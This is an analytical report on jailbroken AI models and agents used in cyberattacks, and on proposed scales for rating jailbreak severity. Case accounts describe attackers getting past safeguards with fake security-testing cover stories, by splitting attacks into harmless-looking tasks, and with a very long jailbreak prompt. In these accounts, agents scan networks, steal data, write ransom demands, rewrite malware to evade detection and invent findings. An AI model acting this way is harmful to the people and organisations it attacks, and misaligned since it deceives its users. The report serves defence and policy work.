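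Astra is also much better at long cyber tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% on a benchmark of attack scenarios, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra succeeded at least once on nine of the ten long scenarios. OpenAI rates it as able, with the right tools and access, to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Fewer jailbreaks may work on Astra than on GPT-5.6, but an attacker could do more with one that kept working for a whole task.

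In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview then exceeded that trend.

The evidence for Claude Fable 5.1, also released in September, comes from Anthropic and outside firms working with the company. AISI did not test the model before its release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that its automated attacker did about as well against the new model as against Fable 5. Trajectory Labs worked for about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

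The firm did get four exploits by dividing the work between models. It asked Fable 5.1 for pieces that looked defensive or educational, such as a fix for a flaw and a program to test the fix. These requests did not state the overall aim, and the safeguards blocked requests that did. A less capable model supplied the steps that turned the pieces into an attack. Six other attempts of this kind produced no working exploit.

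This approach avoids having to keep one model compliant over a long task, because the model is allowed to answer each request. But it is slow, because each success applied to a single task and took a lot of manual work. The attacker also had to understand the attack well enough to divide it up. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have produced comparable results without Fable 5.1's help. If so, Fable 5.1 gave the attackers little uplift, but Anthropic presents this as an expectation, not a test result.

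## What have attackers done with jailbroken agents?

Before agents, criminals mainly used unrestricted chatbots to write text. WormGPT, which went on sale in July 2023, reportedly ran on GPT-J, a small open model, and its creator claimed to have trained it further on malware and phishing templates. It had no safeguards, so using it required no jailbreak. Some later services did rely on jailbreaks. Cybersecurity Help's *Cybercriminals weaponize jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* reports that sellers on a criminal forum offered "uncensored" versions of commercial models, including one that allegedly ran on xAI's Grok with added instructions to bypass its safeguards.

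Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested two successors in late 2025. WormGPT 4 cost $50 a month or $220 for permanent access, and KawaiiGPT was free. Between them, they produced a convincing phishing email, ransom notes, a program that encrypts a victim's files and another that copies emails. The programs were rudimentary, and the customer still had to get into a victim's computer and run them. The market also looked small. WormGPT 4's Telegram channel had 571 subscribers, and KawaiiGPT's creator reported just over 500 registered users.

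These chatbots left the break-in to the customer. In 2025, attackers began to give that part of the work to agents.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes the operation to the Chinese state. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry said that China does not support hacking. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions and chemical manufacturers. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

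To get Claude to cooperate, the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms testing their clients' defences. Their software also split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked harmless on their own. Earlier experiments had found that models were least likely to refuse this kind of request, in which only the purpose of the whole sequence is criminal.

Anthropic's account separates what people decided from what the model did:

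| Stage | People | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Chose each target and set up the cover story | Very little |
| Surveying networks | Gave the initial instruction | Mapped systems and listed services at several targets at once |
| Breaking in | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack (2–10 minutes in one example) | Found a flaw, then wrote, tested and used an exploit (1–4 hours) |
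| Moving through a network | Approved the use of stolen passwords and access to the most sensitive systems | Collected passwords and worked out what each one opened |
| Taking data | Approved what to take (5–20 minutes in one example) | Searched databases, copied records and sorted them by intelligence value (2–6 hours) |
| Keeping records | Used them to resume work or hand it to another team | Wrote them throughout |

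The group used mostly free, ordinary tools, and the code it wrote itself connected them to Claude. The agent ran the tools on several networks at once, which the group would otherwise have had to do by hand.

### How much of the work did Claude do?

Based on the speed, volume and pattern of the activity, Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work on its own. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, several per second, which is too fast for a person typing. Claude also read far more data than it wrote. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model was analysing stolen files, since it would have written more if it had been explaining things to a person.

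Anthropic gives no formula for turning these observations into a percentage. In its two timed examples, people account for only about 3% to 5% of the time if one compares low figures with low and high with high, so its estimate of 10% to 20% for human effort must count something besides time. The high speed is good evidence that nobody was typing the commands, but weaker evidence about who made the decisions, because an ordinary scanner also works faster than a person. A group can also let an agent issue nine tenths of the commands while still deciding whom to attack and what to steal.

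Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries. According to Anthropic, the operators had to check every result carefully, which remained an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Such careful checking is hard to reconcile with reviews lasting a few minutes, unless the group's software did some of it or the examples did not include all of it.

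Outside researchers soon challenged the account. Several articles covered their objections, including Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), and the education company DeepLearning.AI summarised them in *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*. The researchers accepted that AI speeds up tasks such as analysing logs. But in their experience, agents needed human help to complete multi-step tasks and were not much better at automating attacks than decades-old hacking tools. "The threat actors aren't inventing something new here," wrote one of them, Kevin Beaumont. According to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, others suspected that the claims were marketing and thought that Anthropic had played down the human role.

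The doubt about what agents can do is now harder to justify. By mid-2026, the UK AI Security Institute had seen a Claude model complete an entire attack on a weakly protected simulated network. The point about familiar tools was fair, but Anthropic had also made it.

A harder problem is that Anthropic's report on the campaign gave outsiders little to check. It names no victims and lists no server addresses or malware signatures that other defenders could look for in their own records. MITRE ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, has an entry titled *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, but the entry draws on Anthropic's account and so does not independently confirm it.

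Anthropic's closest thing to a reply came ten months later in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. It does not mention the critics, but it addresses several of their points. It includes server addresses and other technical indicators for some of the newer groups. Anthropic agrees that the attacks were familiar but argues that their cost has changed. It also stresses that people still choose the targets, review the results and turn stolen data into money. None of this adds evidence about the 2025 campaign, so the 80% to 90% figure is still an estimate by the company that holds the logs.

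### Extortion with a coding agent

A month before it detected GTG-1002, Anthropic published a case in which one criminal used Claude Code to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal gave the agent a file of standing instructions that presented the work as authorised security testing.

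Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped the criminal break into networks and extracted passwords. When security software blocked a program, Claude Code suggested ways to disguise it. It then went through the stolen files, used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote a ransom note for each victim. The demands were usually between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, but occasionally higher. Anthropic does not report whether anyone paid.

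A text jailbreak could have supplied some of this. WormGPT 4 also wrote ransom notes, and a chatbot can suggest how to disguise a program. But the criminal would have had to find the right files and paste them into the chatbot for each victim. With tools, the agent could search a victim's records itself and tailor the threat to what it found, such as salaries or the names of donors.

Anthropic later wrote that people had been much more involved in directing this operation than the GTG-1002 campaign. Yet the extortionist may have reached more organisations. At least 17 were potentially affected, compared with a handful of confirmed intrusions in the GTG-1002 campaign. Comparing potential victims with confirmed ones is rough, but the result fits the statement in Anthropic's September 2026 report that "autonomy and harm are separate axes". A person directed every step of the operations behind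 several of the most serious intrusions in that report.

### What one person or a small group could do in 2026

Anthropic also reported that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every kind of attacker it investigated, partly because anyone can now download a ready-made framework for attack agents. One French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, targeted European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. At least 14 of the 42 organisations the activist was tracking suffered a break-in. The activist's agents took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions. The activist then built a site where visitors could search by name for people connected with the targeted movement.

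Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and threatening to leak it, moved quickly in their attacks. In one case, they went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 corporate customers of one software provider, in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all of the work.

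An espionage group that Anthropic links to Russia used AI at every stage of its operations, from building lists of phishing targets to sorting stolen data. Its agents monitored whether security products could detect its malware and, if one could, changed and rebuilt the malware until it escaped detection. Defenders have long relied on each new detection forcing an attacker to spend time rebuilding. With an agent that can run a program, see that it has failed and try again, rebuilding takes the attacker little time. A chatbot could suggest the same changes, but a person would have to test each one.

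Anthropic describes what Claude did in these cases in more detail than how the attackers got it to comply. Some attackers may have needed an elaborate jailbreak, while others may have needed only a plausible request.

The same report covers propaganda operations, which are closer to a text jailbreak because someone still has to get the writing in front of readers. One operation, which Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency, had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, but most of the content that Anthropic identified attracted little attention. The operations that reached the most real people had state broadcasters to carry their material, so, as with phishing, producing the text was evidently not the main obstacle.

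### An attack tool for sale

Attackers can also build a jailbreak into a product, so that customers don't have to find one themselves. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal called Trim, whose posts on a crime forum had been followed by the security company Cato Networks. Trim first appeared in March 2026 with a guide to jailbreaking Claude Opus. Maor dates the post to 13 March, while *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) gives 31 March. On 21 June, Trim returned with a program that scans websites for security flaws.

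The program combined Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5, a Chinese model, with 14 conventional scanning tools. Claude helped assess the most serious flaws, and GLM-5 wrote the reports. Trim advertised that the program could finish a report on a website in under ten minutes.

Tool use probably added less here than in the espionage campaign. The program relied on conventional scanners for much of its function, and a person could run those and paste the results into a chat. The program mainly added convenience, because a customer would need neither a jailbreak nor much knowledge of the scanners. It is unclear how well it worked, since the evidence consists of Trim's own posts and Maor names no victims. Trim was offering free access to the first 50 testers and looking for partners to help make money from the program, and neither Trim nor Maor identifies a paying customer.

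Trim claimed to have adapted a leaked system prompt from Claude Fable 5, which Maor considers a significant escalation. Knowing a model's instructions may help someone work around them. But copying the instructions into Opus 4.8 does not give it Fable 5's abilities, so the tool was not a jailbroken Fable 5.

### Two weeks in a telecom network

The clearest public record of a jailbroken agent at work comes from files an attacker left on an open server. In November 2026, the security company Malbear Labs described an attack on a European telecommunications provider and 13 organisations that used its data centre and cloud services. The agent ran on DeepSeek Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and worked for more than two weeks. Mascellino (2026), in *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom*, reports that Malbear recovered more than 70 session transcripts and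 the agent's own reports.

The operator wrote very little, and many of the messages were as short as "Go on" or "Stop". Others set the range of addresses to attack, put three machines off limits and asked about flaws the agent had listed. The agent did the rest, getting in through a flaw in Cisco's telephone software and then using two much older flaws, catalogued in 2013 and 2020, to reach further systems. It changed its approach without being told to when security software blocked one of its attempts. After the software blocked a program for carrying hidden traffic, the agent wrote a replacement.

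With a chatbot, the operator would have had to be present for each of these setbacks. Because the agent could use tools, the operator could leave it running and check on it later, which saved much of their attention as well as their labour.

The attacker's jailbreak was a prompt of about 78,000 characters, and the transcripts contained no refusals. This is the best evidence from a real attack that a jailbreak can last through a long task. Nobody ran the same attack without the prompt, so it is unclear whether the attacker needed one that long. A model with weaker safeguards might have agreed to a much simpler request.

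The damage is less certain than the method. The transcripts show the agent extracting dozens of sets of login details, as well as account data from a healthcare organisation. The agent also reported reaching millions of patient records through a database that still had its default password. Malbear did not say whether it had checked this with any victim, or whether the attacker had breached all 13 organisations. Claude invented results in the 2025 campaign, which is a good reason not to take an agent's own report as proof.

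### Would another model have served?

The attacker in the telecom case used another model and needed neither Claude nor ChatGPT. In July, *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) had reported an earlier attack of this kind, in which a Chinese-speaking attacker used DeepSeek's models against organisations in Asia. Trim's forum guide recommended several Chinese models for requests that Claude refused, including a version of GLM-5 with its refusals removed.

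Other attackers changed models in the middle of a job. The security company Rapid7 recovered files from a phishing operation whose operator switched providers after one model began to resist, then tried a jailbreak on the next. Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, studied logs of attackers' prompts that AI coding tools had left on computers. Its *Keep going bro, you've got this* describes an attacker who abandoned a model that refused and did the work with an uncensored one. Talos also found that attackers often split risky work into separate tasks to avoid refusals.

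Refusals could also come too late. One operator in the Talos logs was building a tool to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. The model objected repeatedly, but only after it had written the basic tool.

Talos concluded that an attacker's own skill largely determines what they get from a model. The novices in its logs ended up with working programs they could not improve, while experts built sophisticated systems. Moving to a slightly weaker model may therefore make little difference to a skilled attacker but hurt a novice more, because novices depend more on the model's ability.

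It is less clear whether a different model would have served the attackers as well in the two cases from 2025. GTG-1002 connected its tools to Claude through an open standard, so it could have connected a different model, but nobody has shown that the alternatives available at the time could have done the work as well. Anthropic thought the case probably reflected how attackers were using other leading models too, but conceded that it could see only the use of Claude. In the other case, the extortionist depended on the agent to find weaknesses, break in and analyse files, so WormGPT 4, which produced simple scripts, would have been a poor substitute.

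These cases also don't show how easily attackers could replace the strongest models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or Mythos in the period its September 2026 report covers. The safeguards may have kept attackers away, cheaper models may have been good enough for them, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse. If a model can do things that no freely available model can, jailbreaking it would give an attacker more uplift than Trim got from Opus 4.8.

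### How did the attacks come to light?

Providers do not find every case themselves. *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* (Schneier, 2026) describes an attack in which Claude executed thousands of commands on government networks. The security firm Gambit uncovered the attack, and Anthropic then investigated and banned the accounts involved.

| Case | Who found it | How |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Anthropic | The sustained activity eventually triggered its detection systems |
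| Extortion, 2025 | Anthropic | Not explained |
| Mexican government | Gambit | An outside investigation |
| Trim's attack tool | Cato Networks | The seller advertised it on a forum |
| European telecom | Malbear Labs | A routine search for exposed folders on the internet |

The last two attackers were easy to find because one advertised and the other left files where anyone could read them. Talos relied on logs that attackers had failed to delete, and Symantec had to wait for attackers to use its decoy. An attacker who avoids these mistakes and runs an open model on their own machine could avoid detection by all of these methods. The victim might still notice the intrusion but often couldn't tell that an agent carried it out.

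Published cases are therefore a poor basis for estimating how common such attacks are. The number that reach the public depends on three things:

*published cases = attacks × chance of detection × chance of publication*

Suppose companies publish ten cases in a year. If they detect 50% of attacks and publish 20% of those they detect, there were 100 attacks. If they detect 10% and publish 5% of those, there were 2,000. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real rates.

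The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it found. Security companies have a commercial reason to publicise alarming attacks, since they sell protection against them. Anthropic's interests are mixed, because a case like GTG-1002 shows both that its model is powerful and that its safeguards failed.

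Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts is a better guide to how common different kinds of misuse are, because it was not limited to the most striking cases. Few of the account holders used Claude to move through a network they had already broken into, so operations like GTG-1002 were a small minority even among the attackers Anthropic caught. The study cannot show how many attackers Anthropic missed or how many used other companies' models.

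Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine tasks to AI and using it to develop malware. AI may well have contributed, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate its effect from the effects of new orders, more staff or better detection. The figure also combines malware that people deploy themselves with work they delegate to AI, so it does not show how much of the increase came from agents.

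## How do severity ratings score a jailbreak?

The US government placed its first export controls on an AI model after researchers reported a jailbreak, not after an attack. The government and the model's developer disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and they had no accepted scale for measuring its severity. Several organisations have since proposed scales. Companies could use a rating to decide how quickly to fix a jailbreak, and governments could use it to decide whether to intervene, so ratings should distinguish a jailbreak that yields an answer from one that lets a model carry out an attack.

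### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Within days of Fable 5's release in June 2026, US officials received reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it. According to CNAS, Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and shut off the model, so the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using it, including those living in the United States. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the computer-security newsletter Resilient Cyber, dates the order to 12 June and reports that it also covered Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

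The jailbreak produced vulnerability findings and code, but the researchers did not break into anyone's systems. Willison (2026) quotes an account of the test by Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first programme for rewarding people who report flaws and has reviewed parts of the researchers' report. In her account, the researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws and added new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems. The researchers then asked it to fix the code and, in a manual process with several steps, turned its output into scripts that test the fixes.

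If this account is right, the model did little that a defender would object to. Repairing code is routine security work, and a model has to find a flaw before repairing it. The scripts are more ambiguous, because testing a repair usually means trying to trigger the flaw, which an attacker would also do.

Anthropic described the problem as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said it had received only "verbal evidence" of it. The administration stressed that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". According to Resilient Cyber, officials worried that a leading model producing offensive cyber tools would be a national-security risk in the wrong hands. Anthropic's own tests later found that several less capable models could reproduce the findings and demonstrations, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's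 small models.

Those tests are good evidence that the reported output gave attackers very little. They are weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself, because the flaws were public or planted, and an easy test cannot show how much better Fable 5 would have done on a hard one. The same rewording might have worked for flaws that only Fable 5 could find, or it might have failed if a request looked more like an attack. The government and Anthropic could both be right about the facts they cited and still disagree about the danger.

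### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic outlined a scale for rating jailbreaks when it announced Fable 5's return on 30 June, and published a fuller draft a few days later. It is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in its Glasswing programme. The scale is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10 so that software makers and their customers can discuss their severity in the same terms.

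The new scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), has five levels. The lowest, CJS-0, is merely informational, and the other four run from low (CJS-1) to critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A rater scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if misused |
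| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try, and the model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

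Capability gain, the first axis, concerns hacking skill, and a jailbreak scores higher if it helps experts as well as novices. The third axis, ease of weaponization, depends on how much skill with language models the jailbreak requires. A jailbreak that takes a specialist days of prompting but produces expert-level exploits would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

The quality of the output also affects capability gain. If a jailbroken model produces many candidate exploits and only a few work, the attacker needs the expertise to pick those out, so the score falls. A rater therefore has to check both whether the model complied and whether its answers work.

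The rater then adds the four scores and looks up the level for the total. There is one exception:

*if capability gain = 0, level = CJS-0*

*otherwise, provisional level = the band containing gain + breadth + ease + discoverability*

Risks usually multiply when these factors combine. A technique that works on twice as many targets and reaches twice as many attackers could do four times the damage. Adding points can represent this if each point stands for a multiple. For example, if every extra point doubled the risk, two extra points on one axis and one on another would multiply it by eight (2 × 2 × 2). Anthropic describes the scale as "logarithmic in spirit", which is fair because the company has not measured how much risk a point adds or shown that a point is worth the same on every axis.

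The total sets a minimum severity level, which raters may raise if they think the scores understate the danger but may not lower. Anthropic gives three example reasons to raise it. The jailbreak may have produced one output that is serious enough by itself, such as a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software. There may be no quick fix, because the jailbreak exploits something basic about how the model works. Or the jailbreak may become much more dangerous when combined with another known jailbreak.

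Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes some of Anthropic's worked cases from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4. An example of SQL injection (an old way of attacking databases through web forms) that anyone could find in a common tutorial rates CJS-0.

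A minimum that nobody can lower gives some protection against a company that wants to play down an embarrassing jailbreak. But it limits only the last step, so a rater who wants a low result can still give low scores on the axes. The capability gain axis matters most because a zero there ends the calculation.

### How the same jailbreak loses severity

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw, made public in December 2021, in a widely used logging component. In its example, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find the flaw at different times. In the versions set in December 2021, no other tool or model can find the flaw, so the jailbreak gives an attacker something new and is rated severe. In the version set today, every scanner detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even though the model behaves the same way each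 time.

In all of these cases the output is a finding that someone would still have to exploit, so text can rate highly on this scale. A jailbreak that found only Log4Shell would score zero for breadth because it worked on a single vulnerability, but raters could raise the level in just this sort of case. In December 2021, a paragraph describing the flaw would have been more useful to an attacker than an agent that could run only familiar attacks.

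The example also shows that a rating is only valid for a time. Jailbreaks usually become less severe as other tools catch up, but they can also become more severe. If a researcher keeps a technique confidential and someone else later publishes it, its discoverability score rises from the lowest to the highest, even though neither the technique nor the model has changed.

Measuring against existing tools makes sense because blocking something people can easily get elsewhere prevents little harm. Fable 5's classifiers follow the same principle, since they are designed to block the discovery of flaws that other widely available models would miss. But the principle also favours Anthropic in the June dispute. If Haiku 4.5 could do everything in the researchers' report, the jailbreak added no capability and was CJS-0, however broad or easy it was. The government would presumably have argued for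 a higher score based on what the technique might enable next.

Raters face another problem if they count other companies' jailbroken models among the existing tools. Suppose three companies release models with the same new hacking ability, and attackers jailbreak all three in the same week. Each company could rate its own jailbreak zero because the other two models offer the same ability, even though nobody had that ability the week before. Raters could avoid this by comparing each jailbreak with the tools available before any of the three models appeared.

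### Rating how long a jailbreak holds

CNAS published its own proposal on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. It recommended that US government officials judge each jailbreak on universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion.

Three of these resemble Anthropic's axes. Universality is close to breadth, but its top grade is for jailbreaks that work across several fields, such as hacking and biological weapons, while the CJS scale covers only hacking. Unlocks measures how dangerous the resulting content is, counting both the size of the possible harm and the gain over existing tools. It ranges from content that is mild or already available to assistance with severe harm that would otherwise be out of reach. Diffusion measures how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. CNAS distinguishes publishing a technique, which others must still apply, from publishing a prompt they can paste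 in.

CNAS proposes grading a jailbreak's depth by whether it works for a single exchange, for a conversation of several turns, or for long tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Anthropic's draft has no equivalent rating. The UK institute's tests of Fable 5 suggest that one could be useful. The institute's jailbreak produced single answers within hours but was still unreliable on long tasks with tools when the model came out, and a depth rating would record that difference.

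CNAS doesn't assign points to its four axes or say how to combine them, so two officials could agree on all four and still disagree about the overall severity. It proposes that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and decide what to tell the public. Depending on the assessment, the response could range from a simple patch to checking users' identities or, at the extreme, cutting off access. In June, the government went almost directly to cutting off access.

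### Two jailbreaks of the same model

Two hypothetical jailbreaks of a model that can run commands show how the two proposals treat tools. The first gets a single answer, such as exploit code for a known type of flaw, after which the safeguards work again. The second keeps the model cooperating through a long task, in which the model finds a way into a network, tries an exploit, corrects its errors and moves on to the next machine. A few people on a private forum know each technique.

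The scores below are invented, and for simplicity every axis runs from 0 to 4.

| CJS axis | Single answer | Long task with tools | Why they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 | 3 | The agent tests its own work, so the attacker doesn't have to judge which code is good |
| Breadth | 2 | 3 | The long task includes several kinds of offensive work |
| Ease of weaponization | 1 | 4 | The agent runs the attack, while the answer leaves that to a person |
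| Discoverability | 2 | 2 | Equally few people know each technique |
| Total | 7 | 12 | |

The second jailbreak scores five points more, although none of the axes is about tools. If each point doubled the risk, as in the earlier illustration, the second jailbreak would be 32 times as serious as the first. Tool use raises the rating through three axes, most of all ease of weaponization, because Anthropic gives higher scores when the model does more of the work. Breadth also reflects some of the effect of tool use, since Anthropic notes that a broader technique is more likely to cover every step of an attack that takes several.

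The two jailbreaks might score the same on CNAS's universality and diffusion axes. They would differ on depth, where the first gets the lowest grade and the second the highest, and perhaps on unlocks.

The CJS scale has no axis for tools, but it still ranks the two jailbreaks in a sensible order. The missing axis becomes a problem if someone publishes the first jailbreak and packages it so that a beginner can use it. Its discoverability then rises from 2 to 4 and its ease of weaponization from 1 to 3, which brings its total to 11, one point below the jailbreak that can run a whole attack.

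Those two totals might well fall in the same band, but the jailbreaks need different responses. For the long-task jailbreak, the developer should first find and close the accounts that are running attacks. For the published one, many people may already have saved the answers they got, so defenders of the software the exploits target may need a warning more urgently than the developer needs a patch. A responder who saw only the level would miss this difference, so it would help if raters also published the four scores.

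### Does the scale need to count tools?

Resilient Cyber calls Anthropic's criteria a solid foundation but argues that they need to account for which systems the jailbroken model can reach, what it can do without approval and what data it can see. A jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is very different from a jailbreak of a model that controls a company's live systems, even if the technique is identical.

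In a third invented jailbreak, an outsider gets a company's assistant to reveal other customers' records. The model makes one ordinary tool call, which requires no hacking expertise. A rater who took capability gain to mean expertise would give this jailbreak a very low score, or even zero, which would make it CJS-0. But the attacker gained access, and the harm depends on how many records the assistant can open.

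Anthropic's definition leaves some room for a higher score, because it measures how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools and information they already have, and other people's records are information they did not have. However, its examples of existing tools are items such as scanners and public exploit kits, and the top score is for expert-level output. It is also unclear whether a rater may still raise the level after a zero has stopped the scoring.

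Depth would not solve this problem either. The assistant gave up the records in a single exchange, so the jailbreak would get CNAS's lowest grade for depth. A jailbreak that held for hours on an agent whose only tool searches the web would get the highest grade, even if it did little beyond gathering text. Depth measures how long the jailbreak keeps the model cooperating. It doesn't account for the model's tools, which depend on the deployment, and the same jailbreak may work on thousands of deployments.

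The best defence of leaving tools out of the rating is that a developer who receives a report cannot know what every customer has connected to the model, so it can only rate the technique. Each customer could then adjust the rating for its own systems, as companies are supposed to do with CVSS scores for software flaws. Resilient Cyber doubts that they would, because most companies never adjusted those scores. As a compromise, the developer could rate the technique twice, once for a model that can only write and once for a model with a command line and a network connection. Customers would then only need to decide which case was closer to theirs.

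The history of CVSS suggests another gap in severity ratings. A CVSS score measures how bad a flaw could be, but not whether anyone is exploiting it. Resilient Cyber cites research in which fixing flaws by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing them at random. Security teams now combine CVSS with other measures, such as the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a given flaw within the next 30 days. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing federal deadlines for fixes on CVSS and uses a decision method that considers more context.

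The CJS scale has no equivalent measure. Discoverability measures how easily attackers could get a technique, not whether they are using it. A developer with access to its own logs could often detect such use on models it runs itself, but nobody holds such logs for open-weight models that people run on their own machines. Evidence of real use would be a strong reason to raise a rating.

### Competing scales and who controls them

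The security nonprofit OWASP is also developing a rating system, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which is now at version 0.8 and focuses first on the risks of AI agents. It covers many kinds of flaws besides jailbreaks, such as tampering with training data. The newsletter Resilient Cyber says OWASP would be the most natural group to host a shared jailbreak scale, though the newsletter's author is a founding member of the OWASP project.

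0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, at the other extreme, gives a score from 0 to 10 and is part of a programme that pays researchers for jailbreaks. Its anthrax test, for instance, checks how much specific technical content an answer contains, and a jailbreak must score at least 70% to qualify for a reward. This suits text jailbreaks, where the danger lies in the content of the answer, but it would be a poor way to judge an agent, which can do harm while writing almost nothing.

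In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own CVSS-style system. According to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and how easy they are to deploy. These criteria correspond closely to three of the axes in Anthropic's draft, but they do not include tool access.

The Forum's backing could matter more than the choice of axes. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* lists the Forum's members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. If all six used one scale, a government could compare a jailbreak of Claude with a jailbreak of ChatGPT, which was impossible in June. But the list does not include xAI, whose Grok 4.5 was the easiest to jailbreak of the four models FAR.AI tested, or any of the Chinese companies whose models attackers used in several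 of the year's known attacks.

Industry control also raises a problem of trust. Resilient Cyber argues that a scale run by the companies whose models it rates will face the same doubts as software makers who score flaws in their own products. The companies can fairly reply that they know their models best, that they hold the logs, and that someone had to write a first draft. But none of this means they must set the final rating. A company could propose a score and publish its reasons, and an outside body could then confirm or change the score.

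### Reporting a jailbreak

Before anyone can rate a jailbreak, its discoverer has to be able to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to do so. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, and Rich Barton-Cooper has tried to report jailbreaks himself. The routes differ sharply between cyber jailbreaks and those that give help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons:

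| | Weapons: OpenAI and Anthropic | Cyber: Anthropic, for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can submit | Researchers whom the company accepts | Anyone |
| Non-disclosure agreement | Required | Not required |
| Publishing the findings | Only with the company's consent | Allowed after agreeing on the timing |
| Telling other developers | Legally unclear | Allowed |
| Payment | A reward | None |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure. Anthropic opened its cyber channel after the government restricted Fable 5, when the company badly needed to show that it could handle such reports. No comparable crisis has occurred over weapons.

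Another explanation is that the material is dangerous. Nobody can patch human biology the way software makers patch a published flaw, so the case for secrecy is stronger for answers that would help someone make a weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that early disclosure could cause serious harm, but they object that the agreements go much further than that danger requires. Anthropic's agreement covers jailbreaks the company has already fixed, and OpenAI's covers all findings and communications. A company can keep a dangerous answer secret without stopping a researcher from warning another company that the same technique works on its model.

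Silence about jailbreaks could lead to serious harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak AI models for help with weapons, explosives and planning attacks.

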